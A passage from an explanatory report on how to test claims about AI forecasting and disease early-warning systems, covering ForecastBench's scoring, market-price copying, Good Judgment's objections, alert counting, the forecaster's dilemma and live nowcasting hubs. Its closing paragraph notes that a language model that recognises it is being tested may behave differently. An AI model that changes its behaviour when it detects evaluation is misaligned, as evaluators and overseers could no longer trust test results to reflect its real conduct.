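The experts also forecast only six of the events, which is far too few to rank anyone. Bright Line Watch publishes their yes-or-no forecasts in two versions, a plain median and one adjusted for the experts' pessimism. A company that claimed to have beaten the experts would have to state which version it compared its forecasts with, preferably before the outcomes were known.

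Some companies point to their trading profits instead. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Traders bet before the outcome is known, so a complete trading record would be free of leakage. But profit doesn't depend only on accuracy. A bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, which a person with equally good judgement wouldn't have time to do. There is also a selection effect, because founders whose bots lost money have little reason to mention it.

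### Professionals who use AI

The Pros in these contests may be using AI. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Metaculus acknowledges that better AI tools may have helped its Pros, although the Pros it asked said learning to work as a team had helped more. FutureEval therefore compares bots with experts who can use AI, much as the hurricane results compare DeepMind's model with forecasters who could see its output.

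If AI makes the Pros more accurate, Pros working without it would have scored lower, so the near tie understates how well the bots compare with unaided people. The effect could be large. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Pros may gain less because they already have good methods.

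The objection matters less to a buyer choosing between a bot and a panel of experts, because the experts would use AI too. The 2026 results suggest that such experts add little accuracy on short-term questions beyond that of a team of good bots. But a company that claims its AI is better than human judgement needs a different test, in which bots alone, experts without AI and experts with AI all answer the same questions. The experts without AI would be the hardest group to arrange, since even an ordinary web search can now return an AI-written summary.

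## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

FutureEval can compare bots with professionals directly because both answer the same questions at the same time. Other evaluations compare a new model's scores with those of people who answered different questions years earlier. Raw Brier scores are misleading in these comparisons because easier questions produce better scores. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in AI systems' scores.

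Suppose forecaster A answered questions that were nearly settled and forecaster B answered questions that were hard to predict. Prediction markets had a price for every question.

| Forecaster | Forecaster's Brier score | Market price's Brier score on the same questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

A's raw score is far better (lower) than B's, but A did worse than the market price and B did better. Relative WIS (weighted interval score) handles a similar problem by comparing models on the forecasts they share. That comparison doesn't work if two forecasters share no questions.

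### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares new AI systems with superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024. In that round, superforecasters, members of the public and language models answered the same 200 questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report in *ForecastBench* that the superforecasters' median forecast beat the best model, by a margin that would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. AI systems have since entered new rounds every two weeks, without superforecasters.

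Each ForecastBench round has 500 yes-or-no questions. A program writes 250 "dataset questions" from public databases, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. Each dataset question has up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. The other 250 are "market questions" taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Some of these sites combine people's forecasts instead of running a market, but ForecastBench treats their crowd probabilities as market prices too.

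The institute draws the questions and records their market prices ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people in rounds that include them. AI teams get the questions on the due date and have 24 hours to answer, before anyone knows the outcomes.

An entry joins the main leaderboard, the tournament leaderboard, 50 days after its first forecasts, when enough questions have resolved to give a reasonably stable score. The overall score is the plain average of the market score and the dataset score, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

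### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of dataset questions with a statistical model in which each score is the sum of an effect for the forecaster, an effect for the question and an error. Forecasters who answered questions from several rounds link the rounds together. In this invented example, an older model provides the link:

| Forecaster | Brier score, 2024 questions | Brier score, 2026 questions |
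|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Newer model | – | 0.08 |

The older model's scores suggest that the 2026 questions were easier by 0.03. The newer model would therefore have scored about 0.11 on the 2024 questions, slightly worse than the superforecasters, although its raw score is better than theirs.

This reasoning assumes that the older model was equally good in both years. If its knowledge had gone out of date, it would do worse on the 2026 questions, which would make them look harder and the newer model look better than it is. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model's training cutoff is more than a year old. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore requires a chain of models, and each link can add error.

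Market questions need no such chain, because the market price is available for all of them. ForecastBench takes the forecaster's Brier score on each question and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, gives the figures for the superforecasters. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions, and the market price scored 0.1003. The adjusted score is

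0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173,

and the minus sign means that the superforecasters did better than the price.

ForecastBench publishes this result on a scale called the Brier Index, where higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Because an adjusted score can be negative, ForecastBench first adds the market price's average Brier score over all its market questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026. The superforecasters' index was therefore

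100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) ≈ 75.6.

The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. It also isn't strictly proper, because on a single question it depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was strictly proper, then corrected this after readers pointed out the mistake. The rankings are unaffected, because ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root.

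A more practical problem is that the index changes over time even if a forecaster's results do not. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although Dominus calculates that their adjusted score stayed the same. The market questions that had resolved by August were harder on average, so ForecastBench was adding a larger number before taking the square root.

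This makes some comparisons fragile. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the superforecasters' score of 80.3 and the best AI system's 75.8 back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the number that ForecastBench was adding in August, the same forecasts would give Brier scores of about 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error only about a third larger. The difference between the Brier scores is about 0.02 in both cases, so it is more reliable than the percentage.

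Subtracting the market's score may also correct too much. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question is higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.067. A forecaster who gets many questions on which markets score poorly will therefore tend to look better after the adjustment. This seems to matter little for the superforecasters, whose adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179 when Dominus reweighted the questions by how certain the market had been.

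### The July 2026 finding of parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched them.

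The institute tested whether each system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain.

| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would occur by chance 41% of the time. None of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equal accuracy.

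Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, especially with so few human forecasts. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score in August was −0.0220, slightly better than the superforecasters' −0.0173. But the 95% intervals from Dominus are about ±0.017 for both scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the difference is about ±0.024, so the superforecasters could still be better by almost 0.02. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, described the superforecasters' overall lead of 0.017 over the best AI systems as about a year of AI progress.

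The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, that results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results do not appear to have been published by early December. On November 19, Alexander was still citing the July announcement as evidence that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters.

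### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the finding. In *Not So Fast*, it objects mainly that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with people who forecast once, in July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters had little chance to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research on forecasting tournaments shows that teams do better than individuals. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while even a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16.

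These are good reasons to doubt that ForecastBench measures the best that people can do, but its design also helps the human side. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post pointed out that the benchmark compares one model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical member. Some entries, including Cassi's, also combine several models, which reduces this advantage.

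The stronger evidence against the complaint about old forecasts comes from outside ForecastBench. Wilson reports that in FutureEval, professionals working as a team were nearly level with the bots in 2026. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour machines. Dataset questions reward looking up past values and calculating how often something happens, which AI systems do quickly and cheaply. Developers have also had two years to study the question templates, which were new to the superforecasters. The institute partly agrees that market questions test judgement better, so it stressed that Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters on those as well. Good Judgment replies that some market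 questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions.

This objection narrows the finding more than it refutes it. A system could match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still do worse than they do on a client's question about an unfamiliar political crisis. Good Judgment says it has not found AI equal to superforecasters in its own client work, but it gives no scores and acknowledges that the sample is small.

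The last objection is that developers can enter many systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four ranked below the superforecasters.

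Luck is a less convincing explanation for the July result as a whole, because systems from three developers reached about the same level. It could still explain part of Cassi's first place, since the top entry among hundreds is usually lucky as well as good.

### Copying the market price

On the tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench shows models the market price from ten days before the due date, and a model can repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, ahead of newer ones.

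A forecaster who copied every price would score about 70.9 on the market index. Dominus calculates this from 3,175 resolved questions for which both prices are known. The price shown to forecasters had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. Copying the older price therefore gives an adjusted score of about +0.0076, and

100 × (1 − √(0.0076 + 0.0769)) ≈ 70.9.

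On the same day, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Anyone who repeated the price could have earned most of the superforecasters' score, so measuring it from zero overstates their achievement. Copying the price on the due date would have scored 72.3.

ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much the price helps them. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs. The median score was 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%. With the price it rose to 68.1, still below the score for simply copying the price.

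Using a market price is legitimate, because ForecastBench supplies it and a sensible forecaster would consider it. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Cassi's system makes its own forecast first, then compares it with the price and reconsiders if the two differ a lot. Bastani and colleagues reported that this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But a company that advertises such a score should say that its system saw the price. Otherwise, a buyer might expect the same accuracy on questions that have no market.

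High correlation with the price doesn't prove copying either, because a system that reasoned its way to the same probabilities would also correlate with it. Running the system without the price, and without letting it search for one, would distinguish copying from independent reasoning.

### The test of 527 entries

Dominus tested whether any of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions had beaten the market price. For each entry, the analysis drew a random sample of its questions 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the entry's average adjusted score each time. The spread of these averages shows how much the score depends on which questions the entry got.

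With this many tests, some entries will appear to beat the price by luck. Before any correction, 437 entries were significantly worse than the price. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the price, about two would look significantly better by luck, and two did. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

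The two that came closest were Cassi's system from May 2026, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. Dominus argues that both should be judged without the correction because other people had named them in public weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024, but much less convincing for Cassi's system. The institute named that system because it was leading the same leaderboard, largely on the same results, so it had already been selected for doing well.

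The arithmetic and the scoring rule match what the institute has published. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions, and the index formula is the one in Kučinskas and colleagues. But Dominus describes the result as 442 entries that did worse than the price they were shown, which is wrong in two ways.

The test used the price on the due date, while ForecastBench showed entrants the price from ten days earlier. An entry that copied the older price would have an adjusted score of about +0.0076 and could be among the 442 losers. The institute told Dominus that the later price is the right standard because tournament entrants can look it up with search tools. That standard is fair for those systems, but it makes the test harder than the description suggests.

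Many of the 527 entries also seem to have had no access to a price. The tournament leaderboard lists only 273 entries, and the files Dominus used appear to include ForecastBench's own runs without the price. These runs scored close to 50, so they would add many losses to the count. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no better than copying the older price would have. The other 69 scored higher, although some may have been lucky.

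The result that no entry was significantly better than the price also depends on correcting winners and losers separately. If all 527 results were pooled in one two-sided test, the hundreds of clear losers would relax the threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would pass. Separate correction is the better choice here, because hundreds of bad entries shouldn't make it easier for another entry to count as significantly better. Still, the result means that the evidence for any winner is weak, not that all 527 entries failed to beat the price. The superforecasters had only 57 questions, too few to prove a small advantage among so many tests.

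### Parity and added value

A company could claim that its system forecasts as well as superforecasters, forecasts as well as the market, or provides information the market lacks. A system that copies the market price could meet the first two claims but not the third.

| Claim | What it requires | Could a copy of the current price satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with superforecasters | Similar accuracy to superforecasters on comparable questions | Only if superforecasters are no better than the price |
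| Parity with a market | Similar accuracy to the price on the same questions | Yes |
| Added value over a market | The price and the forecast together are more accurate than the price alone | No |

An AI system that matches a market's accuracy is most useful on questions that have no market, provided it didn't need market prices to reach that accuracy. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* back-test in which an AI system was about as accurate as the market on US interest rate decisions. The system's explanations listed market-based trackers as a main source, so someone who could already see those trackers would have gained little from its forecasts.

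A forecaster can add value even if it is less accurate than the market price. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them probabilities of 90% and 50%, for a Brier score of 0.130, and a forecaster gave them 45% and 85%, for a worse score of 0.163. Averaging the two forecasts gives 67.5% for each event and a score of 0.106, which is better than either. The AIA Forecaster's back-test on heavily traded markets showed the same pattern, and Alur and colleagues found that the best combination gave about a third of its weight to the AI.

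ForecastBench's adjusted score doesn't measure this kind of value. If everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score changes every forecaster's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows that this can reward access to the market price. In the July 2024 round, the market price beat all 130 model entries, and 14 of the top 15 had been shown the price.

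Vaticinus Research, whose members develop forecasting systems, measured added value directly in 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026. For each entry, it fitted one statistical model that predicted outcomes from the price alone and another that also used the entry's forecasts, then calculated how much the forecasts improved the logarithmic score. Fitting and scoring a model on the same questions makes even useless forecasts appear to help, by about 1/(2N) on average for N questions, so the researchers subtracted that amount.

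The average gain from language models was about 0.001, and it did not grow with newer models. This is like raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60% to 60.1%. The average gain for individual superforecasters in the 2024 round was 0.091, like raising that probability from 60% to about 66%.

This is good evidence that standard language models with simple prompts, which made up most of the entries, add little to a market price. It is weaker evidence about the best AI systems. Systems from outside teams, which often did their own research, had a higher average gain of 0.004, but almost all of it came from a single round.

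The human figure is also uncertain, because it rests on 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. Part of their lead over the market price may have come from fresher news. Vaticinus Research gives the market price a Brier score of 0.131 on those questions, while Dominus gives 0.1003 on a set with one extra question. One question can't explain that gap, so Vaticinus Research probably used an older price. The superforecasters' lead is 0.044 in the first analysis and 0.017 in the second. If the age of the price explains the difference, more than half of the larger lead came from comparing their forecasts with an outdated price.

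Results for systems that do their own research are mixed. Murphy compared four of them with a baseline that used no language model and instead repeated the market price on market questions and used past frequencies on dataset questions. The baseline scored 69.9 overall on the Brier Index. Only Murphy's own system was significantly better, at 73.3, and that score came from a back-test. Most of its lead came from dataset questions, where the baseline was weak. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions was not statistically significant.

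How much a system adds also depends on the market. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that combining a language model's forecasts with a market's or crowd's required smaller corrections where more people had taken part, probably because those people had already used most of the available information. So a company that shows its system adds value on thinly traded questions has not shown that it would improve the price in a busy market.

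## Testing claims of early warning and situational awareness

In public health, situational awareness means knowing what is happening now, even though the data arrive late and incomplete. Companies and researchers offer nowcasts and alerts for this purpose. A nowcast estimates a quantity, such as how many people infected this week will be hospitalized. An alert is a decision to warn someone, for example that a cluster of pneumonia cases in one city may be the start of an epidemic.

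Evaluators can score nowcasts much as they score forecasts, because they can eventually compare every nowcast with a final figure. Alerts are harder to test because a system can also be right or wrong when it sends no alert, and nobody records the days when it was right not to send one.

### Who warned of COVID-19 first?

BlueDot, a Toronto company that uses AI to look for disease outbreaks, alerted its clients to COVID-19 on December 31, 2019. People often credit it with the first warning, but the company claims only that it was ahead of the World Health Organization, by five days in one place and by "nearly a week" in another.

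In February 2020 the Associated Press reconstructed the order of the alerts in an investigation that PBS also published, as *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* The investigation also covers HealthMap, a service at Boston Children's Hospital that automatically scans online news and social media, and ProMED, a network of volunteer medical experts.

| When | What happened | Stated seriousness |
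|---|---|---|
| December 30, Wuhan | Li Wenliang, a hospital doctor, warned former classmates in a social media group | – |
| December 30, about 7 p.m. in Boston | Marjorie Pollack of ProMED began work on an alert after a contact emailed her | – |
| December 30, 11:12 p.m. | HealthMap sent an automatic alert about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan | 3 out of 5 |
| About 30 minutes later | ProMED sent a more detailed report | No number given |
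| December 31 | BlueDot alerted its clients | No rating given |
| Early January | Metabiota, a company in San Francisco, notified its clients | No rating given |

HealthMap's automated system sent the first public alert outside China. Fortune (2020) also puts HealthMap's warning a day before BlueDot's. The alert was a one-line email reporting seven people in critical condition, according to the Pulitzer Center, and HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise its importance. Pollack had started work four hours before it went out, and what she had read alarmed her enough to gather a team.

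These systems picked up reports by people in Wuhan, including a notice from a local health agency, rather than predicting the outbreak. BlueDot's alert may not have been independent of ProMED's, since BlueDot often uses ProMED reports.

The comparison with WHO is also uneven. The five-day lead is presumably over WHO's first public report, but WHO receives HealthMap's data too, so its staff could have known of the outbreak well before publishing anything. WHO is also expected to verify a rumour before reporting it, which a company alerting its clients doesn't have to do.

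Even if a system was clearly the first to warn of an outbreak, that would be weak evidence that it gives good warnings. The Associated Press compared such systems to car alarms, "easily triggered and sometimes ignored". To judge HealthMap's alert, a health official would need to know how many other alerts HealthMap had rated 3 out of 5 that year, and how many of those were false alarms. Hindsight bias makes those other alerts easy to overlook, because the Wuhan alert is the one people remember.

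### What counts as early

Event-based surveillance means scanning news and social media for outbreaks, as opposed to counting cases and laboratory results. Researchers measure its speed by intrinsic timeliness, the time from the start of the outbreak to the alert, and extrinsic timeliness, the time from the alert to the official report. BlueDot's claim of five days refers to extrinsic timeliness.

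*Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evaluations. Depending on the disease, system and region, alerts came between 20 days before the official report and one day after it. They came 19 days to three months after the first case, which investigators identified later. In one evaluation, systems detected only 9.2% of seasonal flu outbreaks within a four-week window.

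A long lead over the official report can mean the alert was unrelated to the outbreak. If a system reports "unusual fever" in a large country every month, one of those alerts will precede the next epidemic by a few weeks. Shen and colleagues therefore propose an early detection interval, which begins with the first genetic evidence that a virus has entered a country and ends when case counts visibly start to rise. An alert before this interval is probably about something else, and one that comes after it adds little to the official data.

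Shen and colleagues calculated the interval for the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 117 countries. The median was 28 days, which shows how much time an early alert could save. However, they did not score any alert system, and their dates are uncertain. Where a country had more than one source for the variant's arrival, the earliest and latest dates differed by a median of 16 days, more than half the median interval. Low-income countries had a median interval of only 16 days, possibly because they sequence fewer viruses and notice arrivals later. The interval also excludes some useful alerts, such as a report of an unusual cluster of illness before anyone has sequenced the virus.

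### Counting every alert

Suppose three systems monitor 100 cities for a year, divided into 13 four-week periods. An outbreak begins in 20 of the 1,300 combinations of city and period. Each alert covers one city for one period. It is a hit if an outbreak begins in that city during that period and a false alarm otherwise.

| System | Alerts | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Outbreaks detected | Alerts that were right |
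|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 | 45 | 5 | 75% | 25% |
| B | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 83% |
| C (always warns) | 1,300 | 20 | 1,280 | 0 | 100% | 1.5% |

If all three systems warned of the year's worst outbreak, all three companies could advertise that they predicted it. System C's company could add that its system has never missed an outbreak. Sixty alerts sent at random would have caught about one outbreak, so A and B both have skill.

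Whether A or B is better depends on how much an early detection is worth relative to a false alarm. If detecting an outbreak early is worth v times the effort of investigating an alert, A's net value is 15v − 60 and B's is 10v − 12. A is better when v is above 9.6, or when an early detection is worth more than about ten investigations. A national agency worried about a pandemic might well accept that tradeoff, but a small health department with two investigators might not.

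Averaging lead time over only the detected outbreaks can make a system look better when it misses difficult ones. Suppose that A warned 14 days ahead of ten outbreaks and two days ahead of the other five it detected. Its average lead is 10 days. If it had missed those five, it would be a worse system, but its average would rise to 14 days. Counting every miss as a lead of zero corrects this, giving averages across all 20 outbreaks of 7.5 days for the better version and 7 for the worse one.

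All these figures depend on rules that the company could change afterwards in its own favor, such as how close in time and place an alert must be to an outbreak and how large a cluster counts as an outbreak. Alerts that come with a probability are easier to judge, because evaluators can apply the Brier score to every city and period, including those without outbreaks. HealthMap's "3 out of 5" was a rating of seriousness, so evaluators cannot score it this way.

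### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after disasters favours people who always predict disaster. Newspapers usually look back at forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, after prosecutors said they had failed to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior judgement.

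A proper score stops being proper when evaluators choose the cases by their outcome. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who believes that a disaster has probability p and reports q normally expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = p. If evaluators score only the cases where a disaster happened, the second term disappears, and the remaining p(1 − q)² is lowest at q = 1, whatever the forecaster believes.

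Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another knew only the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
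|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Reports the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's error was about four times the best forecaster's over all outcomes, but the extremist had the lowest error on the highest 5% of outcomes. The ranking also reversed when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and Lerch and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) or the logarithmic score. The effect is strongest for events that are hard to predict. When the predictable part of the outcome was large enough, the best forecaster ranked first even on the extreme cases.

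Evaluators who care mostly about disasters can use a weighted score that still includes every case:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx.

The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies a weight w(x), which can be 1 for values above a danger threshold and 0 below it. It measures only how well the forecaster judged the chance of passing each dangerous level, but it includes quiet days, so false alarms worsen the forecaster's score. On this score the extremist fell back to last place, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster. In most of the simulations, however, weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was more accurate.

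*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that separating cases by whether the event happened is enough to introduce a bias. Calibration checks avoid this bias because they group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome.

### Nowcasting hospital admissions in Germany

A live nowcasting study avoids the dilemma by scoring every day, including uneventful ones. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports one that ran from November 22, 2021 to April 29, 2022. The target was the number of people per 100,000 inhabitants who were hospitalised with COVID-19 and whose positive tests the authorities had registered in the past seven days. Germany tied its restrictions to this figure, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9.

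The official figure for the current day was always much too low, at only 50–60% of the eventual total, because many of the people it would eventually count had not yet gone to hospital or their admissions had not been reported. The share also varied by state, from over 75% in Bremen to under 50% in Saxony. A reported value of 4 would therefore have risen to less than about 5.3 in Bremen but more than 8 in Saxony. Politicians applied the thresholds to the uncorrected number.

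Each day, eight teams, including one from a newspaper, estimated the final values for that day and the previous 28 days. Wolffram and colleagues registered their plan on November 23, a day after the nowcasts began but long before the final values were known. Under the plan, they would treat the data as it stood on August 8, 2022 as final.

Most models had about 80% less error than the uncorrected figures, as measured by the weighted interval score (WIS), and the best had about 90% less. These reductions are less impressive than they sound, because the uncorrected figures are a very weak baseline for anyone who knows about the delays. A model that simply multiplied recent figures by a correction factor had the best overall score at state level, by a narrow margin. For the most recent week, which matters most to officials, the average of all eight models did best.

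Nearly all the models were overconfident and their estimates too low, mainly because most teams ignored hospitalisations reported more than about 40 days late. The ranking also depended on the date planned for the final data. With later data, the best single model overtook the average even for the most recent week, so researchers free to choose the date afterwards could have chosen which of the two came out ahead.

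The nowcasts also failed when officials badly needed them. In mid-November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports. Most models treated the missing reports as a lack of patients, so their combined nowcast was much too low. The team noticed the problem at the time and warned about it on its website, but a back-test on clean data could easily have missed it.

### Nowcasting virus variants in the United States

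Estimating which variants of a virus are spreading is harder because the list of variants keeps changing. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hub that began collecting such estimates in October 2024. Every Monday, a program lists up to nine common variants and groups the rest as "other". By Wednesday, teams estimate each variant's share of infections in each state for every day from 31 days ago to 10 days ahead.

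The hub waits 90 days for laboratories to submit their virus sequences before it scores the estimates. By then, scientists may have split one variant into two. The hub sorts the sequences by the classification in use on the day of the nowcast, so that teams don't lose points for missing a variant that hadn't been named yet. It also leaves out any day for which some sequences were already available, since a team could otherwise gain by copying the early data.

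Early data can be badly misleading. On February 19, 2025, the sequences available outside California seemed to show a variant called 25A jumping from under 25% to 50% in a week. The complete data showed a gradual rise. A system that sent an alert whenever a variant doubled its share would have raised a false alarm about how fast 25A was rising.

From October 2024 to June 2025, the hub compared five models with a baseline that pooled all US sequences and made the same estimate for every state. Outside California, no model had a better Brier score than this baseline, and the closest had 0.3% more error. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, did consistently worse than the baseline, perhaps because its developers had built it for longer forecasts. In California, two models from the state's health department beat the baseline by 1–2%, probably because they used local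 data that arrived sooner.

The baseline had an advantage over its rivals because the organisers filled in its estimates for dates before April 2, 2025 afterwards. They used only the data available on each date, which kept out later sequences, but whoever designed the baseline could already have seen how the winter went. A pure back-test has a bigger problem, since it may lack the data needed to reconstruct the variant classifications used at the time. For this reason, *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026), which used similar targets over earlier years, had to apply a single fixed classification.

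Beating the baseline would not have shown that a model can warn of new variants, because the hub doesn't ask teams to predict them. The hub added variant 25A to its list of variants on February 5, 2025, about a month before 25A became dominant, and the models did worst in the variant's early weeks.

### A live warning system and a set of case studies

*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test of a system that combines Google searches with official data to warn of the start and peak of outbreaks of flu-like illness, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in all 50 US states. The test ran from August 2024 through the 2024–25 season. The system detected 98% of outbreak starts, about five weeks ahead on average, and 97% of peaks, about two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its alerts were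 right.

These figures cover hits, misses, false alarms and lead time, which is far more than BlueDot's claim does. At 82%, the system would send about 22 false alarms for every 98 outbreaks it detected. The 98% is less impressive than it looks because flu reaches every state nearly every winter, so warning each state on the same date every autumn would also detect most outbreaks. The timing is the useful part of the claim, and the researchers say they narrowed it from a range of 10–20 weeks to 2–6 weeks. The fair baseline is therefore a warning based on each state's usual outbreak date.

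The test also covers one season, and the system's developers reported the results themselves. *A Prospective Real-time Early Warning System to Anticipate Onsets and Peaks* (2025), the preprint that first reported them, came out after the season had ended. Dated alerts in a public archive, like a hub's forecast files, would let outsiders check the count. Success with familiar winter diseases is also weak evidence that a system would notice an unfamiliar one, as HealthMap did in 2019.

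EpiGuard, a warning system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses a language model to gather official data on more than 50 diseases and choose among more than 30 forecasting models (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *EpiGuard*). In a back-test on the last fifth of each data series, it had 9.68% less error than the next best system on Chinese data and 14.04% less on US data. The systems it was compared with did not include a "no change" forecast, although EpiGuard's own collection of models contains one. On the Chinese data, Toto 2.0, another model in that collection, performed better alone than EpiGuard did.

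That back-test measured the accuracy of forecasts, not of warnings. As evidence of timeliness, Wei and colleagues describe a case in which EpiGuard predicted a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice, while rival systems' predictions stayed nearly flat. In another case, Oklahoma reported measles after 74 weeks without any, and three states with strong flight links to it had reported cases in the previous month. Both accounts may be accurate, but Wei and colleagues do not count the rises that EpiGuard predicted and that never came, or the states with the same flight links that stayed free of measles. They also found, across many cases, that data on national activity and flights improved predictions of where a disease would return, which is better evidence that such data helps.

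Under EpiGuard's published rule for setting alert levels, false alarms could be common. When the system has enough data, it rates the risk as "critical" if the latest count is at or above the 90th percentile of past counts. In a steady series, that happens in about one week in ten. For 50 such diseases in one region, it would mean about 260 critical ratings a year with nothing unusual happening. Taken literally, the rule would even give a critical rating to a state with no measles if it had also had none in at least 90% of past weeks, because the 90th percentile would then be zero. The software presumably handles this case differently, but a full count of its alerts would show whether it does.

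### When a language model is aware of its situation

AI researchers use "situational awareness" in another sense, to mean a language model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as which model it is, today's date, and whether it is being tested or talking to a real user. This matters for testing because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

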